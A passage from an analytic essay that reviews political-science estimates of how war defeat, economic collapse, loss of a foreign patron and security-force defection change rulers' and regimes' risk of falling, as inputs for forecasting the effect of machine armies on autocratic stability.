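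Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that a war's outcome affects the tenure of democratic leaders less than that of nondemocratic leaders, and that democratic leaders fare relatively well after losing office. They use this to explain why democracies avoid war, especially with each other. In their account, a leader who can survive a bad settlement, or at least retire safely after it, has less reason to fight on.

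The older result does not really contradict them. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson found that defeat and high costs raised the risk for leaders of every type. The difference they reported between regimes concerned experience in office, not the penalty for losing. Democratic leaders also leave office quickly in any case. Goemans's very imprecise estimates give the leader of a parliamentary democracy at peace a 12% chance of avoiding a regular exit for five years, while an autocrat is almost certain to avoid one. A study that measures time in office from the start of a war will therefore find democratic leaders leaving sooner whether or not the war hurt them.

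Defeat could still harm democratic leaders even if war outcomes are only weakly linked to their time in office. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson also found that democratic leaders choose wars they are less likely to lose, which leaves few democratic defeats to study. When Goemans repeated his analysis for separate types of regime, defeat raised the hazard of forcible removal in all of them. The effect on democratic leaders' overall time in office can still be small, because coups against them are so rare. In Goemans's model, a parliamentary leader who took office lawfully and stays at peace has about a 1% chance of forcible removal in the first year. Multiplying that hazard by eight raises the chance to about 8%, which is easy to miss among all the leaders who lose elections.

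Croco and Weeks (2016), in *War outcomes and leader tenure*, argue that comparing democracies with autocracies leaves out leaders' culpability and vulnerability. A leader is culpable if people hold him responsible for taking the country into the war, and vulnerable if domestic institutions give anyone the means to remove him, and autocrats differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. Croco and Weeks find that war outcomes affect the tenure of culpable democratic leaders and of culpable autocrats who are vulnerable. They find no such effect for autocrats who are harder to remove, whether or not they are culpable.

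If they are right, the average effect of defeat on democratic leaders understates the effect on those who chose their war, because the average also includes leaders who inherited one. An average for nondemocratic leaders would be too low for culpable, vulnerable autocrats and too high for secure ones. Saddam Hussein fits the secure type. He invaded Kuwait, lost the war of 1991, put down the uprisings that followed, and ruled for another twelve years until a foreign army removed him.

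Goemans's model can't test whether people punish a defeated leader more severely for choosing the war. It has no interaction between starting a war and losing it, so it assumes that defeat has the same proportional effect on leaders who started the war and leaders who were attacked. His figures show a smaller increase in risk for leaders who start a war and lose than for leaders who are attacked, but for this reason they don't contradict the part about culpability.

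### How far defeat resembles replacing soldiers

Defeat in war and a machine army have opposite effects on a ruler's relationship with the soldiers who keep him in power. After a defeat, he needs his soldiers as much as before but can count on them less. With machines that obey him, he needs fewer soldiers, and the risk of a coup or uprising should fall.

The multiplier for defeat does not imply that a loyal machine army would cut the hazard to an eighth. Victory is a better guide to how much protection a ruler might gain, because winning a war strengthens his position with his army. Goemans found no significant effect of victory on forcible removal. His estimate is too imprecise to exclude a large benefit, but it does not support any particular multiplier below 1.

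Defeat is a closer match for the years when a ruler is still building his machine army. Officers who expect robots to replace them have much the same motive for a coup as officers who face a purge after a lost war, and they still command troops. But a procurement programme doesn't discredit the ruler overnight, make it clear to all soldiers at once that their colleagues have lost faith, or bring a foreign army into the capital. An eightfold rise in coup hazard therefore looks too high for this transition, and the figure of 2.4 for a lost crisis is a more plausible, though rough, guide.

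None of these figures applies to a self-coup or a regime breakdown, because every one of them measures how often individual leaders lose power.

Among the leaders Croco and Weeks study, autocrats who are hard to remove are the most like the ruler Davidson worries about. Losing a war they started had no detectable effect on how long these autocrats stayed in office. If machines made more rulers this hard to remove, defeat would endanger fewer of them, and a multiplier estimated from leaders who depended on human soldiers would overstate the effect of losing a war.

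## Collapse of income

An economic collapse, like a lost war, can make a ruler's supporters less willing to back him, because he has less money for salaries and favours and everyone can see that things are going badly. The measured effect is smaller than that of defeat and harder to estimate, partly because people often confuse being poor with becoming poorer. Poor countries have more coups than rich ones, and countries also have more coups after a bad year than after a good one. The two need separate multipliers, because a rich country in a deep recession is still rich.

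### Becoming poorer

In their study of how leaders lose office, Debs and Goemans estimated a coefficient of −2.518 for economic growth. This makes sense only if growth is a proportion, so that a 10% contraction is −0.10, because if growth were in percentage points, each lost point would multiply the hazard of losing office by 12. Compared with a year of zero growth, a 10% contraction therefore multiplies the hazard by exp(0.2518) = 1.3 and a 30% contraction multiplies it by 2.1.

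Goemans estimated separate growth coefficients for regular exits and forcible removals. The table converts them into multipliers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Event | Coefficient on growth | Standard error | Multiplier for a 10% contraction | Multiplier for a 30% contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular exit | −1.387 | 0.398 | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.24) | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9) |
| Forcible removal | −2.775 | 0.489 | 1.32 (1.20 to 1.45) | 2.3 (1.7 to 3.1) |

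A contraction raises both hazards, whereas defeat raises only the hazard of forcible removal. This is unsurprising, since voters care about the economy at least as much as soldiers do. But the increases are modest. On these coefficients, output would have to fall by 76% in one year to raise the hazard of forcible removal as much as a defeat does in its first year.

Few economies have shrunk by even 30% in a year, so the last column extends the formula beyond most of the data. The effect is also brief, because the model uses annual growth. If a 30% contraction multiplies the hazard by 2.3 for one year and the next nine years are normal, the average multiplier over the decade is 1.13.

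*Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* covers coups alone. It models autocracies where potential plotters cannot observe a ruler's policies and judge him by the state of the economy. In the data, a recession raises the probability of a coup attempt the following year by 47%. Because coup attempts are uncommon in any one year, this is equivalent to a hazard multiplier of about 1.5.

That is a larger effect than Goemans's coefficient implies, which is a multiplier of only 1.09 for a 3% contraction. The two studies count different events, and many of the coup attempts did not lead to removals. Plotters may also respond more to the fact of a recession than to its depth, which a coefficient on growth would not capture well.

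### Being poor

The classic study of income levels, *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), covers 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and identifies poverty as the common denominator of coups. An article in The Globalist reports that each doubling of income per person reduces the probability of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. The figure evidently comes from the same study, since the article credits the researchers with the phrase "coup trap".

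If these are annual probabilities, a doubling of income corresponds to a coup hazard 0.3 to 0.6 times as high, and a halving to one 1.7 to 3.3 times as high. These effects compound, so a country with a sixteenth of another's income (four halvings) would have a coup hazard 8 to 120 times as high. The upper figure is too extreme to take literally, but poverty is clearly associated with a much larger difference in risk than any ordinary recession is.

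Studies disagree, however, about the effect of income level. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* finds only a weak effect on coup attempts. In Goemans's model of forcible removal, the coefficient on income per person is −0.227, with a standard error of 0.111. His article leaves the unit of income to a separate file, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If he used the logarithm of income, as is common, doubling income would reduce the hazard of forcible removal by about 15%, much less than Londregan and Poole found.

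The best-known result on income and the breakdown of democracies comes from Przeworski and his co-authors. *Democracy and Development* found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975, which was $6,055 in 1985 prices. This result can't be turned into a multiplier for poverty, because that would require dividing by the hazard in the richer group, which is zero.

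It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to income itself. Rich countries tend to have long-established courts, parties and professional armies, any of which could make coups rarer. *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Brückner and Ciccone, 2011) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which the link between income and democracy disappears when each country is compared only with itself over time. A country whose income doubles in twenty years will not necessarily develop the politics of one that has been rich for a century.

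The difference between rich and poor countries is therefore more useful for choosing a baseline hazard than a multiplier. Rich countries are the most able to buy large numbers of robots, and they have few coups. A forecaster who multiplies the worldwide coup rate by a factor for AI is starting from a rate that comes mainly from poor countries.

### Expected coups also slow growth

A link between bad economic years and coups doesn't prove that the bad years caused the coups, because expecting a coup can cause a recession. Suppose business owners hear rumours that army officers are plotting a coup. They postpone building factories and move their savings abroad, and the economy shrinks. If the officers act the following year, a researcher sees a recession followed by a coup. Using the previous year's growth doesn't solve this problem if people saw the coup coming more than a year ahead.

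Goemans cites four studies from the 1990s in which the expectation that a leader will be removed irregularly lowers economic growth. Londregan and Poole's "coup trap" is a long-run version of this problem, in which poverty leads to coups and the resulting instability keeps the country poor, which leads to more coups. Some of the multiplier of 1.3 for a 10% contraction probably reflects the effect of coup risk on growth.

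For moves toward democracy, the bias could run the other way. Brückner and Ciccone point out that people who expect reform may invest before it happens. Income then rises shortly before the dictatorship ends, which hides any tendency of downturns to end dictatorships. Errors in the income data, which are large for many African countries, also make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Rain, heat and export prices

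To deal with reverse causation, economists look for an instrument, something that changes a country's income but has no other connection with its politics. In farming countries they often use rainfall, because coup plotters cannot affect it. They estimate how much income changes with rainfall, then test whether political change follows the income changes that rainfall predicts.

Brückner and Ciccone did this for sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. They counted a transition to democracy when a country's Polity score, which runs from −10 (least democratic) to +10 (most democratic), rose from zero or below to above zero. For example, droughts came before free elections in Madagascar in the early 1990s and in Mali in 1992. Across the region, 10% less rain lowers income per person by about 0.8%, and political change follows a year later.

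The main estimate is that a temporary 1% fall in income raises the annual chance of a transition by 1.3 percentage points. The average chance is 3.6%, so the fall multiplies it by about 1.4. If income had no effect, a result this strong would occur less than 3% of the time. An ordinary regression on the same data, without the rainfall instrument, shows no effect.

A multiplier of 1.4 for losing 1% of income suggests a much stronger effect than Goemans's 1.3 for losing 10%, although the events differ. It should not be extended to an economic collapse, because a country would have to lose about three-quarters of its normal rainfall for rain alone to reduce income by 10%. Brückner and Ciccone also estimate that a recession raises the chance of a transition by 23.5 percentage points. They count any year in which income is below the country's own trend as a recession, so roughly half of all years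 should qualify. If every recession had this effect, the average chance of a transition would be at least 12% instead of 3.6%. The estimate can at best describe recessions caused by a lack of rain, and it may be too high even for those.

A simpler comparison in the same data avoids this problem. Twice as many transitions followed years in the driest fifth of a country's record as followed years in the wettest fifth. This suggests a multiplier of about 2 for a very dry year relative to a very wet one.

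Rain might also affect politics without affecting income. Floods can block the roads to a demonstration, and families hit by drought may send their young men to the cities, where organising is easier. However, Brückner and Ciccone find no significant effect of rain on either income or transitions in countries with relatively small farming sectors, which supports their view that rain affects transitions through income.

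They found almost no effect of rain on coups against democracies. But they had only 255 country-years of democracy, and the multiplier for 10% less rain could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. Goemans's coefficient implies a multiplier of only 1.02 for the resulting 0.8% fall in income. A study of this size could not have detected such a small effect, so its result is not evidence against an effect of income on coups.

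*Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh, 2010) extended the approach to countries around the world and added temperature and each country's export prices as instruments. It counted the start of any rise of at least three points on the Polity scale within three years, in countries that were not already well above the threshold for full democracy. There were 118 such events in 2,897 country-years, or 4.1% a year. The table uses estimates from the paper's appendix to show how much one lost percentage point of growth raises that chance.

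| Instrument | Increase in annual chance (percentage points) | Standard error | Approximate multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary regression) | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.02 | 1.00 to 1.05 |
| Rainfall, temperature and export prices together | 1.40 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.0 to 1.6 |
| Rainfall | 1.12 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| Temperature | 1.73 | 0.78 | 1.4 | 1.0 to 1.8 |
| Export prices | 0.04 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.3 |

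The combined estimate is close to Brückner and Ciccone's, but much of it comes from temperature. The estimate from rainfall alone is not statistically significant, and the one from export prices alone is close to zero. Rainfall and export prices also predict growth too weakly to be reliable instruments on their own, so even their wide confidence intervals may be too narrow.

The effect disappears when Burke and Leigh measure democracy differently. With Przeworski's yes-or-no classification, one percentage point less growth lowers the chance of democratization by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.42. With scores from Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, the effect is close to zero. Burke and Leigh reply that these measures record change too late. For example, Benin called a national conference and a referendum on a new constitution in 1990,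 but Przeworski and his co-authors date its democracy from the 1991 election. The point about timing is fair, but an effect that depends so much on how researchers date events is fragile.

Burke and Leigh find no clear effect of growth on moves away from democracy. Their estimate rests on 63 events and is too imprecise to rule out a multiplier of about 1.4 for each point of growth lost. The weather studies therefore provide some evidence that bad years cause autocracies to open up, but they are of little use for forecasting how often democracies fall.

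### When the ruler gets richer

A crash leaves a ruler with less money to pay his supporters, whereas automation may leave him with more money and fewer people he has to pay. Goemans's growth coefficient can be applied to growth instead of a crash to estimate roughly how much the extra money would help him. A year of 10% growth multiplies the hazard of forcible removal by 0.76, compared with a year of no growth. Burke and Leigh find that good and bad economic shocks have effects of about the same size on democratic change, which gives some support for using the coefficient this way.

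But the ruler's budget may not be what matters. Brückner and Ciccone found no significant effect of rainfall on government or military spending. They favour an explanation from Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, which is about citizens rather than the ruler's supporters. In bad times, people have less to lose by leaving work to protest, so a revolt becomes more likely. The ruler could promise them lower taxes, but they know he can break that promise once the economy recovers and they are back at work. To avoid a revolt or costly repression, he has to give up some power permanently.

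With automation, the ruler's tax revenue might grow quickly while millions of people lose their jobs. Burke and Leigh's model assumes that people give up less by protesting when the economy is weak, and they note that the drop may be especially large for someone who becomes unemployed. A country could therefore have record growth and large crowds of people with little to lose. In that case 0.76 would be too favorable to the ruler, unless he also had machines to confront the crowds.

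The growth coefficient also cannot reflect the benefit of needing fewer supporters, because no ruler in these studies could replace most of his guards. Rulers with large oil revenues are a closer comparison to rulers with AI, because both can grow rich without most of their citizens' work.

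## Loss of a foreign patron

Foreign governments have supplied some rulers with weapons, advisers and sometimes whole armies. A foreign patron's soldiers have no relatives in the crowd and will not have to live under the next government. In this respect they resemble machines more than the ruler's own conscripts do, but the patron can withdraw them.

### Western and Soviet clients

*The Durability of Client Regimes* (Casey, 2020) covers every autocratic client regime from 1946 to 2010. It found that only Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse. Sponsorship by the United States, France or the United Kingdom had no association with a regime's survival.

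Casey described the same pattern in a 2024 interview on the Democracy Paradox podcast, *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats*. Autocracies with a foreign backer lasted slightly longer on average than those without one, but Soviet clients accounted for the whole difference. Western clients lasted about as long as autocracies with no backer.

The article's abstract gives the direction of the Soviet effect but no hazard ratio. Casey attributes the effect to Moscow protecting its clients from military coups, and he told Democracy Paradox that the military never ousted a Soviet-backed regime. As a rough calculation, if coups cause about a third of autocratic breakdowns, a patron who prevented every coup and changed nothing else would multiply the hazard of breakdown by about 0.67, lowering the average for autocracies from 4.6% a year to 3.1%.

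The absence of coups could also be partly due to luck. Afghanistan, Cuba, Ethiopia, Mongolia, North Korea, South Yemen and Vietnam had a combined total of roughly 200 country-years of Soviet support. If coups ended 1.5% of autocracies a year, we would expect three of these regimes to have fallen to coups, and the chance that none did would be about 5%. The six Soviet allies in Eastern Europe add another 240 country-years, but coups were rare in Europe anyway.

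Casey's result also does not prove that the patron caused the difference in survival. Most Soviet clients were communist one-party states, and some of these lasted for decades without Moscow's help. Yugoslavia broke with the Soviet Union in 1948 and Albania in 1961, and both regimes survived until around 1990. The Western result could understate the effect of support. If Washington mostly helped dictators who were already in trouble, its aid may have kept some of them in power without making them outlast other autocrats.

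In *Interstate Patronage and Client State Repression*, a dissertation on American patronage, Turner (2024) objects that Casey concentrates on the military and gives too little weight to economic and political support. If some of the regimes Casey counts as unsponsored received large amounts of such support, his comparison would understate the effect of having a patron.

### What patrons did to their clients' armies

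Casey argues that each superpower modelled the foreign armies it built on its own. American advisers wanted officers to be professional and independent, and to stay out of politics. In a fragile dictatorship, such an army was the strongest organisation in the country and had no particular reason to obey the dictator.

His main example is South Vietnam, where American advisers built up the army from the mid-1950s. President Ngô Đình Diệm gave important commands to political allies, set up overlapping intelligence agencies and created a separate paramilitary force. The Americans thought he was wasting their aid. In November 1960 American-trained paratroopers nearly overthrew him, and when he called the American embassy he did not get the clear support he expected. His paramilitaries held out until loyal troops arrived. He responded with more purges, which angered more officers, and three years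 later he fell to a coup that the United States supported. About half a dozen more changes of regime followed within a few years.

The Soviet Union helped its clients copy the system it used to control its own army. Political officers served alongside commanders, the ruling party had cells in military units, and the security service watched for disloyalty. An officer who wanted to plot a coup had to assume that someone near him would report it. These armies weren't necessarily good at fighting. Casey says Moscow struggled to build effective forces in Afghanistan and Ethiopia, but they posed less of a threat to their rulers.

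### Having a patron and losing one

Casey compares regimes that have a foreign patron with regimes that do not, so his result does not measure the effect of losing one. People who cite patrons in arguments about coup risk usually mean such a loss, as when Soviet support ended in 1989. Patronage is voluntary, as Turner emphasises, and either side can suspend or end it. To estimate the effect of ending it, a researcher would have to follow clients before and after the break and compare them with similar clients whose patron stayed.

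If having a patron multiplies the hazard by 0.67, inverting that figure gives a multiplier of 1.5 for losing one. This assumes that an abandoned ruler is in the same position as one who never had a patron. He may be worse off, because his army may run on imported fuel, his budget may depend on foreign grants, and everyone knows that his protector has left. But he may be better off if the patron leaves behind a party that controls the army.

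Inverting the multiplier for having a patron can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of losing one, as the Western result shows. If having an American patron has a multiplier of 1, the inversion implies that losing one has no effect. But South Vietnam fell in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left and while Congress was cutting its aid, and the Afghan republic fell in August 2021, before the American withdrawal was complete.

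There is no good statistical estimate of how much a foreign patron's withdrawal changes the risk of regime breakdown. *Foreign aid, democratization and autocratic survival* (2014), a research review, describes the effects of aid on autocrats as mixed, so there is no agreed figure from which to estimate the effect of losing even the money alone. The best evidence comes from individual withdrawals.

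### Eastern Europe in 1989

The Soviet Union gave the communist governments of Eastern Europe cheap energy, weapons and the prospect of rescue. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany in 1953, a revolution in Hungary in 1956 and a reform movement in Czechoslovakia in 1968. After that, people who thought about challenging their government had to consider whether Soviet troops would intervene.

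Soviet economic support declined first. Moscow cut oil deliveries to several allies in 1982, and they borrowed heavily from Western banks. These governments were in economic trouble for most of the decade, but none fell during that time.

In December 1988 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation should be free to choose its own system, and announced he would withdraw some of his tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Poland's election tested this promise the following June, when the opposition movement Solidarity won almost every seat it was allowed to contest. By late August a Solidarity adviser was prime minister, and Moscow had accepted his appointment. Hungary opened its border to fleeing East Germans in September.

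On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The more than 300,000 Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. The East German police and soldiers who had gathered to stop the march did not fire. The party leader, Erich Honecker, lost his post within ten days, and the Berlin Wall opened in November. By the end of the year, the communist parties of Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania had also lost control or were giving it up.

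These governments therefore lost the expectation of Soviet rescue while their own armies and police were still fully equipped. Most of the Soviet troops did not leave until the 1990s, but people no longer believed they would intervene. A policeman in Leipzig who fired on the crowd in 1989 could no longer count on the Soviet army to protect him from the consequences.

Romania doesn't fit this account well. Soviet troops had left in 1958, and its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had kept his distance from Moscow for years. His regime still fell when the army changed sides during an uprising in December 1989. Romanians had seen the other governments fall, so revolt spreading from one country to the next explains part of what happened that year.

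### Afghanistan from 1989 to 1992

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and fought the rebel groups known as the mujahideen. The last Soviet troops left on 15 February 1989. Many foreign observers expected President Mohammad Najibullah to fall within months.

In March the mujahideen attacked the eastern city of Jalalabad. Najibullah asked for Soviet air strikes and Gorbachev refused, so he knew that nobody would rescue him. But Moscow kept sending him billions of dollars a year in weapons, fuel, food and money. His army held Jalalabad with the help of Soviet-made missiles. A year later his defence minister attempted a coup, and loyal forces defeated it.

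Najibullah used the supplies to pay militias as well as soldiers. The most important militia was a largely Uzbek force in the north under Abdul Rashid Dostum, which fought for the government as long as the government could provide for it.

In September 1991, a few weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to stop arming the two sides from 1 January 1992. The Soviet Union dissolved in December, and Russia did not take over the payments. Without fuel, much of the Afghan air force could not fly. Najibullah could no longer give the militias what he had promised, and he tried to replace a northern general who was close to Dostum. Dostum went over to the rebels, and the main northern city, Mazar-i-Sharif, fell in March. Najibullah said he would resign. In April militiamen stopped him at Kabul airport as he tried to leave the country, and the mujahideen took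 the capital later that month.

Najibullah survived for nearly three years after Soviet troops left, but fell less than four months after Soviet supplies stopped. Here too, the expectation of rescue failed first, but the regime survived its loss, perhaps because his soldiers had no safe way out. Many of his officers expected the mujahideen to kill them, whereas a policeman in Leipzig could hope for an ordinary life under a new government. The officers therefore had a reason to keep fighting until the fuel and money ran out.

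### Counting the Soviet withdrawals

Other Soviet clients lost their patron in the same years. Communist regimes ended in Mongolia, Ethiopia and South Yemen, as they did in Afghanistan and the six Eastern European countries. They survived in Cuba, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam, although Cuba's economy shrank by about a third. Ten of these fourteen regimes therefore broke down between 1989 and 1992, or ten of sixteen if we include Angola and Mozambique, where the ruling parties stayed in office.

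Spread over four years, these losses imply an average hazard of 25% to 31% a year, 5 to 7 times the long-run average for autocracies. But the six Eastern European regimes fell in a single chain of events, and counting them as one lowers the estimate to 3 to 4.5 times the average.

Even this may be too high. Autocracies in Chile, Nepal and Zambia also ended around this time, and none of them was a Soviet client, so some of the apparent effect of Soviet withdrawal was part of a worldwide change. But most of the Soviet clients had been more stable than the average autocracy while Moscow supported them, so the increase was larger relative to their own past. A multiplier of 3 to 7 for the first few years is a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong.

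Whether a regime survives the loss of a foreign patron seems to depend partly on what it controls without that patron. The communist parties in Cuba and Vietnam, which survived the loss of Soviet support, had won power in their own revolutions and controlled their own armies. In most of Eastern Europe, Soviet power had installed the regimes that fell.

### Ties to many autocracies

Casey looks at one powerful sponsor at a time. In *Ties to the Rest*, Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz (2017) ask whether autocracies last longer when they have close ties with other autocracies of any size. They studied 250 regimes between 1949 and 2008 with a proportional-hazards model, controlling for economic growth, the share of the world's countries that were autocratic, and ties with democracies. The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of tie multiplies the hazard of breakdown.

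| Tie to other autocracies | Size of the increase | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 18.3% of GDP | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.41 |
| Migration | 8.9% of the population | 0.76 | 0.60 to 0.97 |
| Diplomatic ties | 4.6 per million inhabitants | 0.61 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| Closeness on the map | 186,652 km less total distance | 0.83 | 0.68 to 1.01 |

These results suggest that foreign support protects autocrats more widely than Casey found. Tansey and colleagues argue that businessmen and officers who profit from a foreign connection don't want to risk it by changing the government, and that autocratic neighbours help each other because they fear unrest will spread. Saudi Arabia, for example, intervened to protect Bahrain's monarchy during the Arab Spring. Partners can also weaken sanctions. Friendly states resisted Western measures against Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe, while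 the officers who seized power in Haiti in 1991 had few such partners and did not stay in power long.

If the trade figure were causal and also held in reverse, losing trade worth 18.3% of GDP would multiply the hazard by about 7, which is hard to believe. Some of the association probably runs from survival to trade, because longer-lived regimes have had more time to build up trade. Tansey and colleagues acknowledge this problem for trade and diplomatic ties but consider it less serious for migration, where the estimate implies that losing the tie multiplies the hazard by only 1.3. A regime's ties in these data also shrink when a partner becomes a democracy, even if the two countries trade as much as before.

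In the same study, regimes that traded more with China and Russia had a higher risk of breakdown than others with the same total trade with autocracies (multiplier 1.6, interval 1.0 to 2.5). This counts against the idea that a patron protects a regime. Having many partners may be safer than relying on one or two large ones, though weak regimes may also turn to China and Russia because nobody else will deal with them.

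### How close the comparison is

The loyalty of a patron's army, like that of a machine army, doesn't depend on the people it confronts, but it belongs to the patron, not the client. In December 1979 the Afghan ruler Hafizullah Amin asked for Soviet troops to protect him, and those troops stormed his palace and killed him. A president whose robots are controlled by a foreign supplier, or by the company that trained them, would be in a similar position.

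Casey's explanation also makes Soviet sponsorship a poor guide to what happens when a ruler replaces his soldiers, because outside Eastern Europe Moscow mostly helped its clients monitor the soldiers they already had. The multiplier of about 0.67 for preventing coups is therefore better evidence on AI systems that monitor an army than on robots that replace it. The American record suggests a risk while soldiers are still being replaced, since a ruler who accepts advanced equipment may strengthen the officers who operate it.

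The withdrawals are most relevant to countries that would buy their machines abroad. Najibullah's aircraft stopped flying when fuel deliveries ended, and in 2021 the Afghan air force lost the American contractors who maintained its planes. A seller could cut off imported robots even faster by withholding software updates. For a ruler who depends on such a seller, a plausible starting point is to multiply the hazard of regime breakdown by 3 to 7 temporarily after a cut-off. This multiplier does not apply to the few governments that could build and run a robot army themselves.

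## Security forces that defect and security forces that stay loyal

A foreign patron can withdraw its soldiers, but a ruler's own soldiers and police stay, and when a crowd fills the capital they have to decide whether to fire on it. Their decisions are the most direct evidence of how much a ruler depends on human cooperation. Some researchers have compared uprisings in which the security forces defected, meaning they refused orders on a large scale, with uprisings in which they did not. Others have studied regimes whose forces almost never refuse orders.

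### Where the "46 times" figure comes from

The most often quoted figures come from Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Most of these aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The paper defines defection as a large-scale, systematic failure by soldiers or police to carry out orders, and excludes individual deserters and officials who changed sides.

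Stephan and Chenoweth sorted the outcomes into success, limited success and failure, and estimated how much defection multiplied the odds of full success relative to failure. They report significance levels for these odds ratios but no standard errors. If they used the usual test, the significance level limits how wide each confidence interval can be, and the last column shows that limit.

| Campaigns | Number in the model | Ratio for defection | Widest possible 95% interval |
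|---|---|---|---|
| All campaigns that met a violent crackdown | 234 | 4.44 | 1.4 to 14 |
| Nonviolent campaigns | 94 | 46.51 | 2.5 to about 860 |
| Violent campaigns | 173 | 2.10 | Not significant |

If the interval for nonviolent campaigns is nearly that wide, a true ratio of 5 would fit the data about as well as one of 400. The estimate of 46.51 may also be too high, because the model estimates 20 numbers from only 94 campaigns, and models with so few cases per estimate tend to exaggerate ratios. The same model gives the Cold War a ratio of 0.03, which would mean that the Cold War divided a nonviolent campaign's odds of success by more than 30.

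Stephan and Chenoweth write that defections make nonviolent campaigns "forty-six times more likely to succeed". Others have repeated this figure, including the sociologist Sharon Nepstad in the slides for a talk on the Arab Spring (*Civil Resistance and Military Dynamics*). It cannot be true as a statement about probability. About 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns involved defections, so the other 48%, about a quarter of all nonviolent campaigns, succeeded without any. Even if every campaign with defections had succeeded, those without them would have succeeded 35% of the time. The success rate with defections was therefore less than three times the rate without them.

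### From odds to probabilities

The confusion is between odds and probabilities. A 20% chance of success means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5, which is a probability of 92%, or 4.6 times the original probability. The table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities.

| Chance of success without defection | With a ratio of 4.44 | With a ratio of 46.51 |
|---|---|---|
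| 10% | 33% (3.3 times) | 84% (8.4 times) |
| 20% | 53% (2.6 times) | 92% (4.6 times) |
| 35% | 71% (2.0 times) | 96% (2.7 times) |
| 50% | 82% (1.6 times) | 98% (2.0 times) |

These figures count every campaign as either a success or a failure. Adding a category for limited success lowers them slightly. For example, if 20% of campaigns without defections succeed, 20% have limited success and 60% fail, the model's estimated chance of full success with defections is 89% instead of 92%.

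Even the smaller numbers in brackets apply only to campaigns that have already started, so they are not hazard multipliers. Most countries in most years have no campaign. The updated version of this dataset lists 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006, or roughly one new campaign for every 35 country-years. Multiplying a country's annual hazard of regime breakdown by 46, or by 4.6, would treat every year as a year of mass uprising in which the army changes sides. The ratios also ignore time, because a win after one month and a win after ten years each count as one success.

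Williamson's master's thesis, *A long walk to freedom?* (2018), comes closer to estimating a hazard because it uses the updated dataset year by year. In its most cautious model, defection raises a nonviolent campaign's chance of success in a given year by almost 14 percentage points. If the chance without defection is between 10% and 20% a year, defection multiplies the hazard of success by about 1.9 to 2.6. This range is far more usable than the figure of 46, although it still applies only while a campaign is under way.

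### Soldiers who follow the winner

Soldiers facing an uprising, like soldiers facing a coup, want to be on the winning side. Williamson explains that a soldier who joins a failed uprising may lose his job or be shot, while one who stays loyal to a fallen ruler may be purged or put on trial. Each soldier watches what the others do, so a few defections can set off many more.

So some defections result from the ruler's fall rather than cause it. In an extreme case, if every army changed sides an hour before the president fled, defection would perfectly predict success without causing any of it.

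Peru in 2000 shows how this can happen. President Alberto Fujimori had won a third term in a fraudulent election, and tens of thousands of people protested for months. On 14 September, a video of his intelligence chief bribing a congressman aired on television. Within days Fujimori announced new elections and promised to leave office early. An army officer, Ollanta Humala, led a small rebellion weeks later, and in November Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. A researcher would record a defection and a success in the same year, but the president had promised to go before any soldier rebelled.

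Stephan and Chenoweth cannot tell whether defections help campaigns succeed or whether campaigns that are already succeeding attract defections, because they counted any defection up to the end of a campaign. They acknowledge that their design does not establish causality. Williamson's yearly data help a little, but when a defection and a success fall in the same year, it is unclear which came first. The effect of 1.9 to 2.6 is therefore probably too high.

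A soldier who changes sides because he expects the ruler to fall can still help bring about that fall. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* describes defection as both a reaction to a movement's likely success and a cause of that success. Some rulers who seemed certain to fall might have survived if all their palace guards had stayed at their posts.

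### Refusing quietly and changing sides

The word "defection" covers very different behaviour. Nepstad arranges soldiers' responses on a scale from loyalty through shirking, selective compliance and desertion to open disobedience and mutiny. A soldier who shirks may arrive late, aim high or report that the road was blocked, which leaves the crowd in place even though he has not changed sides.

Researchers have sometimes disagreed about what counts as defection. Stephan and Chenoweth write that in many of Europe's 1989 revolutions, officials and civilians changed sides but the security forces did not. Nepstad describes large-scale defections in East Germany that year. The police and soldiers in Leipzig who did not fire could fit either description.

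These disagreements may explain why Stephan and Chenoweth found no clear link between nonviolent protest and defection in older data, even though soldiers who dislike shooting unarmed people should defect more often when protesters are peaceful. They estimated that nonviolent methods multiplied the odds of defection by only about 1.5, with an interval from 0.9 to 2.6, so they could not rule out that the methods had no effect.

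Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that a single measure of defection hides opposite effects. They distinguish between the burdens a soldier faces in repressing people, in fighting and in leaving. They find that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to lead soldiers to shirk, to publicly criticize the regime or support the opposition, and to withdraw their support from the regime. Desertion and side-switching are more likely during violent campaigns. This makes sense, because a soldier facing armed rebels may be killed if he stays, and the rebels have an army he can join.

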